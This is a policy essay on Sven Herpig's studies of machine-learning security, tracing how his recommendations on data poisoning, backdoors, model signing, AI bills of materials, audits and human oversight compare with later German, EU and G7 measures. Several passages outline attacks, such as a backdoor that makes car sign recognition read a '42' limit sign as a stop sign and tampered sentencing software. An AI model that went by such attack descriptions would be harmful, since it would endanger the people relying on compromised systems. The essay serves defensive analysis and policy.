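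Raff and colleagues give companies a way to decide whether to use a *robust* model, which attackers can't easily fool but which usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of its inputs that come from attackers. If a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth having only if the loss of accuracy is smaller than A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, the loss must be less than 0.95 percentage points, even before counting the extra cost of training. They conclude that a robust model isn't worth it for most companies.

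The result changes quickly when attacks do more harm. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same equation justifies giving up almost nine points of accuracy. In military use, an attack may kill people. Raff and colleagues accept this and make exceptions for banks, for companies whose models other businesses build on, and for governments, whose adversaries are "literal nation-states with enormous resources". Their position on national security is therefore close to Herpig's.

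Herpig gives two more reasons for starting there. The first is that theft is especially serious when the training data include intelligence reports or recordings of military manoeuvres. The second is that different opponents attack different things, so he wants threat models for each domain. A criminal might use ransomware against the computers that run a model, while a foreign company or intelligence service would rather steal the model's design and training data. A military unit might alter its appearance so that an autonomous weapon doesn't recognise it.

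But even a powerful state will often prefer a simple break-in. Herpig's examples of government security failures are the WannaCry ransomware, the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management and an intrusion into South Korea's military network. None was an attack on machine learning. Soldiers facing an autonomous weapon are a better example for his argument, because they may have no access to its computers and can change only what its sensors detect.

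### Dependence on American and Chinese models

Herpig wrote that companies and universities do the leading research, mainly in the United States and China, and that every other state might depend on one of those countries for the machine learning in its armed forces. Much of what could go wrong with a military system would then originate with outsiders whose work its owner can't inspect.

By November 2026 politicians in the United States were also worried about depending on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on Chinese *open-weight* models, whose learned numbers anyone can download. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding platform Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use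 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Herpig had described the same problem with pre-trained models, but no organisation in the Microsoft survey chose a supply-chain attack as its biggest threat.

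The joint report combines dangers that need different responses. Supply is at risk because Chinese developers may tighten their licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Attackers can also use the models as tools rather than target them, as one reportedly did with a DeepSeek model when breaking into South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Herpig's concern matches a different finding, that the models' behaviour and security properties may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

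The House Select Committee on China's announcement of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says that China is trying to get US companies "addicted", and the first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. That might solve the problem for the US government, but a German ministry that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would still be relying on training it hadn't seen. Open weights at least let the ministry run the model on its own computers and keep sensitive data there, unlike a foreign cloud service.

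### Is security a precondition?

In his summary, Herpig calls security "a precondition for successful digitalisation" and concludes that national AI strategies must include it. But in his final chapter he says almost the opposite, that digitalisation seems to be quite successful although information security is in a dire state, and that it is hard to predict whether machine learning will be any different. He repeats this doubt in the summary, one paragraph after stating the precondition as a fact.

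The doubt is better supported. The internet and connected household devices, Herpig's own examples of neglected security, spread all the same.

Herpig doesn't need the stronger claim, because a technology can succeed commercially while its failures do serious harm, often to people who never chose to use it. That harm is reason enough to secure the machine learning used in border control, policing and weapons, whatever happens to the technology in general. It is a weaker reason to put security at the centre of a national AI strategy, which also has to cover research funding and help for small companies. For a film recommendation service, Raff and colleagues' calculation may well show that expensive defences aren't worthwhile.

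## What it recommended and what Germany and the EU did

Herpig set out his advice to governments in three texts within about a year. The 2019 study ends with a list of about fifteen fields that need further thought, including methods for validating data, guidelines for protecting classified training data, a procedure for reporting weaknesses responsibly, and penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Herpig doesn't say who should do what in any of these fields, but promises concrete recommendations from the working group later. He is firmer about national security, where he wants people to understand, test and secure every application before they use it, and to keep "a finger near the button".

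Herpig's April 2020 article for EU Cyber Direct addressed the EU and took most of its proposals from the 2019 list. The new occasion was the European Commission's White Paper on AI, published that February. Herpig quoted its idea that the law should require high-risk applications to withstand both open attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms. He welcomed this as a first step and urged the EU to follow through.

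Herpig (2020) published the final eight recommendations in October 2020 in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, based on both parts of the series. The supply chain is everything that goes into developing a model, from data and labelling services to software and chips. He left open whether governments should use laws or softer means, so that countries with different habits could all use the advice. That suited a transatlantic working group, but it left out the most contentious question, who has to comply. The eight recommendations do not include protecting classified training data, which both earlier texts mention.

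### Ordinary security first

Herpig begins with conventional information security. Cloud servers and developers' accounts need the same protection as any other important system, and frameworks such as the BSI's IT-Grundschutz already describe how to provide it. He particularly stresses detection, because developers who don't notice poisoned data will keep delivering the affected model to customers instead of retraining it on corrected data.

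For *high-risk environments*, where a compromised model could cause deaths or violate basic rights, Herpig suggests incentives for detecting breaches and a duty to share information about them. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 partly creates such a duty by requiring operators in critical sectors to report significant incidents. This works for a break-in at a power company, but much less well when a model has been poisoned without anyone noticing, because nobody knows there is an incident to report.

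Herpig also recommends borrowing best practices from other fields, such as industrial control systems, where engineers try to get security right before installation because later repairs are difficult. He writes that developers must rebuild a compromised model from scratch and that the vulnerable version has to stay in use until they finish. Both claims are too strong, because he also mentions "neural cleanse", a method of finding and removing a backdoor in an existing network, and an operator can switch a model off if an alternative is available.

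### Signatures and lists of ingredients

Herpig wants suppliers to digitally sign datasets, programming libraries and pre-trained models. To sign a file, the supplier computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. A developer can then use the supplier's public key to check that the file is the one the supplier signed.

He combines this with a *software bill of materials*, a list of a product's components and their origins. If a popular dataset turns out to be poisoned, anyone with such a list can check whether their models used it. Herpig's version might also record the security measures at each stage. For high-risk uses, he suggests that governments fund or run secure collections of verified datasets, libraries and models. He admits in a note that such a collection would be a prime target and a possible single point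 of failure.

A signature can't show that a file was clean when it was signed, and the same is true of the signed training examples that Raff and colleagues suggest. A supplier who had unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

The BSI later worked on similar lists with agencies abroad. Its *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on the minimum contents the following May. The BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN, led the work. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI congratulates both agencies on negotiating the result.

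The G7 list includes each model's producer, its hash and its *lineage*, meaning the earlier model that developers adapted to make it. Whoever writes the list signs it, so a buyer can verify the list and then check the model against the listed hash. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the list also covers the origin of datasets and the defences against adversarial inputs and prompt injection. This is very close to what Herpig had asked for.

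However, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the minimum elements are not mandatory. A company that renames an adapted Chinese model to hide its origin, as the two US House committees feared, is unlikely to disclose its lineage voluntarily. Someone other than the model's producer may also write the list. The signature then proves who wrote it, but that person may know little about how the producer trained the model.

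### When a person has to approve

Herpig recommends designing models for high-risk environments on the assumption that an attacker will get in, as security specialists often do with other systems. He calls for checks on the input, redundant systems and a "better safe than sorry" approach when several evaluations disagree. He also wants a person involved wherever feasible. A *human in the loop* must approve before the system can act, while a *human on the loop* can stop or delay a system that acts by itself.

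Herpig warns that a person may have this control formally but not in practice. The person may lack the time or information to check a decision. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which is called *automation bias*, and a "moral buffer" can make them feel less responsible for the outcome. In some cases, such as automated air defence, there is no time for approval.

Two hypothetical attacks that Herpig describes for other purposes illustrate the problem. In one, an attacker plants a backdoor in the sign recognition of autonomous cars, so that the cars treat a speed limit sign of 42, which normally doesn't exist, as a stop sign. The cars brake at once, and no passenger could react in time. In the other, an attacker manipulates software that advises judges to make it suggest longer sentences for members of a minority. The judges have plenty of time, but each suggestion may look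 reasonable by itself, and they would have to compare many cases to see the pattern.

Another problem with human approval, which Herpig overlooks, is that a person can only approve or reject what the system reports. If face recognition misses a wanted man, or a network monitor fails to flag a theft, nobody has anything to review. Human approval is therefore much better at stopping false alarms than at catching evasion.

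The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopts a similar safeguard. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them and are aware of automation bias, though this awareness does not give them more time to decide. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by face, two people must generally confirm the match separately. This rule is stricter than anything Herpig proposed.

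### A place to exchange threats

Herpig wanted a permanent forum in which researchers, companies, governments and civil society could share information about threats to machine learning. Members would investigate weaknesses in the supply chain, rehearse attacks and develop a way to report flaws in open datasets and libraries. He preferred to use an existing body, but suggested a European or transatlantic Information Sharing and Analysis Center as an alternative. Banks and energy companies already have such centres, where competitors warn each other about attacks.

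The EU has probably done least on this recommendation. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the European Commission promises more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market and a secure testing platform for sectors such as energy, health and public administration. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is to help draw up a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI. The Commission's summary of the plan doesn't mention a forum for sharing information about attacks on machine-learning systems. Much of the plan is about using AI to find vulnerabilities and defend networks, a subject Herpig deliberately left out.

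### A catalogue for auditors

Herpig's most detailed proposal is modelled on C5, the BSI's catalogue of minimum security requirements for cloud services. A provider hires an auditor to check whether it meets the requirements, and customers can read the auditor's report. Herpig wanted a similar catalogue for every service provider in the machine-learning supply chain, with a new audit at least once a year. The audit would cover only the parts specific to machine learning, so a small company running a training tool on a cloud service that already complied would need an audit only of the tool. Governments could add requirements for particular uses, though Herpig thought the riskiest uses might need certification under other frameworks.

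BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (AIC4) on 2 February 2021, less than four months later. It has the modular structure Herpig described. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. A customer usually needs both audit reports to judge a service.

AIC4 is voluntary and narrower than Herpig's proposal, since it covers only cloud services and not the whole chain of data brokers, labellers and tool makers. The BSI explains in its question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, that it takes no part in the audits and doesn't see the reports. It also considers how far anyone can audit robustness an open question. The provider has to analyse its service's robustness, take measures to improve it and disclose the limitations, and the customer decides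 whether that is enough.

The AIC4 catalogue, designed in 2021, is also getting old. The BSI wrote it for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, and has chosen not to update the current version while international work on test criteria is still changing quickly. It did update C5 in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). Like AIC4, C5 is formally non-binding, but many service providers are legally required to meet it, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. Lawmakers could also require companies to meet AIC4, but the audits would then use the 2021 criteria.

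The BSI has since produced criteria catalogues for particular sectors, which fits Herpig's idea of adapting a common framework. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes one for generative AI in public administration and another for testing AI systems in finance.

### Research and literacy

The two remaining recommendations are broader. Herpig wanted governments to support research on subjects such as robustness and privacy, create joint degrees in machine learning and information security, and put secure machine learning on the agenda of bodies such as Germany's Cyberagentur. To improve understanding, he proposed a showroom where politicians could see applications and ask about their risks, basic training for everyone in the supply chain, and plain-language material for the public.

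It is hard to say whether anyone has met these recommendations, because Herpig sets no amounts or targets and almost any research grant or course would count. The Commission's 2026 plan includes a "Grand Challenge" for companies and researchers on AI for cybersecurity, but this would not necessarily fund work on protecting the models themselves.

### Article 15 and the missing standards

The White Paper led to a Commission proposal in 2021 and to the AI Act in 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The 2021 proposal already included data poisoning and adversarial examples, and the final text added tampering with pre-trained components. Providers of high-risk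 systems therefore now have a legal duty to address most of the attacks Herpig mapped that are specific to machine learning.

The duty depends on what the EU counts as high-risk, which the Act mostly defines through lists of uses. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include safety components in critical infrastructure, software for sorting job applications, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Herpig preferred to assess each case, partly because small risks can add up. One compromised smart toothbrush is usually harmless, but an attacker could use thousands of them to overload a power company's computers. A list is easier to enforce, however. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of connected products like the toothbrush.

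Some of Herpig's main examples fall outside Article 15. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although it covers many uses by police and border authorities. Cars come under vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's system for reading stop signs. Herpig's sequel also names software that predicts whether people will commit crimes as a high-risk use that needs protection, but the EU has banned some of this software.

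No one has to comply with Article 15 yet, either. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

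One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first one came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The rest, including the one for cybersecurity, were still in development. Without the cybersecurity standard, manufacturers and the authorities that check their products have to work out for themselves how much protection against data poisoning is "appropriate".

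The process for developing these standards has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only gave Brussels more time and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who shares Herpig's worries could agree that the amendment only gave Brussels more time but still want to keep the Act's requirements.

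The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must test them against attacks and protect them from theft. These duties cover a part of the supply chain that concerned Herpig, because other companies build on these models. There are no harmonised standards here either. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and was relying on a code of practice instead.

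### Evidence of influence

Herpig had access to people who worked on these measures. In October 2019 he spoke at the launch of work on a German roadmap for AI standards, led by the standards institute DIN. In September 2020 he joined ENISA and Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament, on a panel based on the study. He also sat on ENISA's working group on AI, and Sven Jacob of the BSI contributed to both parts of the series. Officials at ENISA and the BSI very probably knew his work, but these contacts don't show that anyone changed a text because of it.

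Like the study, ENISA's threat report of December 2020 follows an AI system through its life cycle and describes what could go wrong at each stage. Herpig sat in the working group and, like its other members, had a chance to contribute. But ENISA's experts could easily have reached the same structure without him, because he took his own stages of development partly from online tutorials by Google and others.

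Article 15 has a source older than the study. In April 2019, the Commission's expert group wrote in its ethics guidelines that developers should protect AI systems from attacks, including data poisoning. The White Paper built on those guidelines.

AIC4 is the most plausible case of influence, because it closely resembles the proposal and came out less than four months after the sequel. But the BSI probably started work on it before the sequel appeared, because it would have had to work quickly to write such a catalogue in that time, and it describes AIC4 as an initial result of the AI centre it set up in 2019. Herpig may well have got the idea from the BSI, since he used the agency's own C5 as his model and had a BSI employee in his working group.

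The case for the bill of materials is weaker. More than five years passed between the sequel and the G7 list, and seven countries' agencies had to agree on it. Software developers were already using such lists when Herpig recommended them for machine learning, and he cites a 2019 blog post that explains them.
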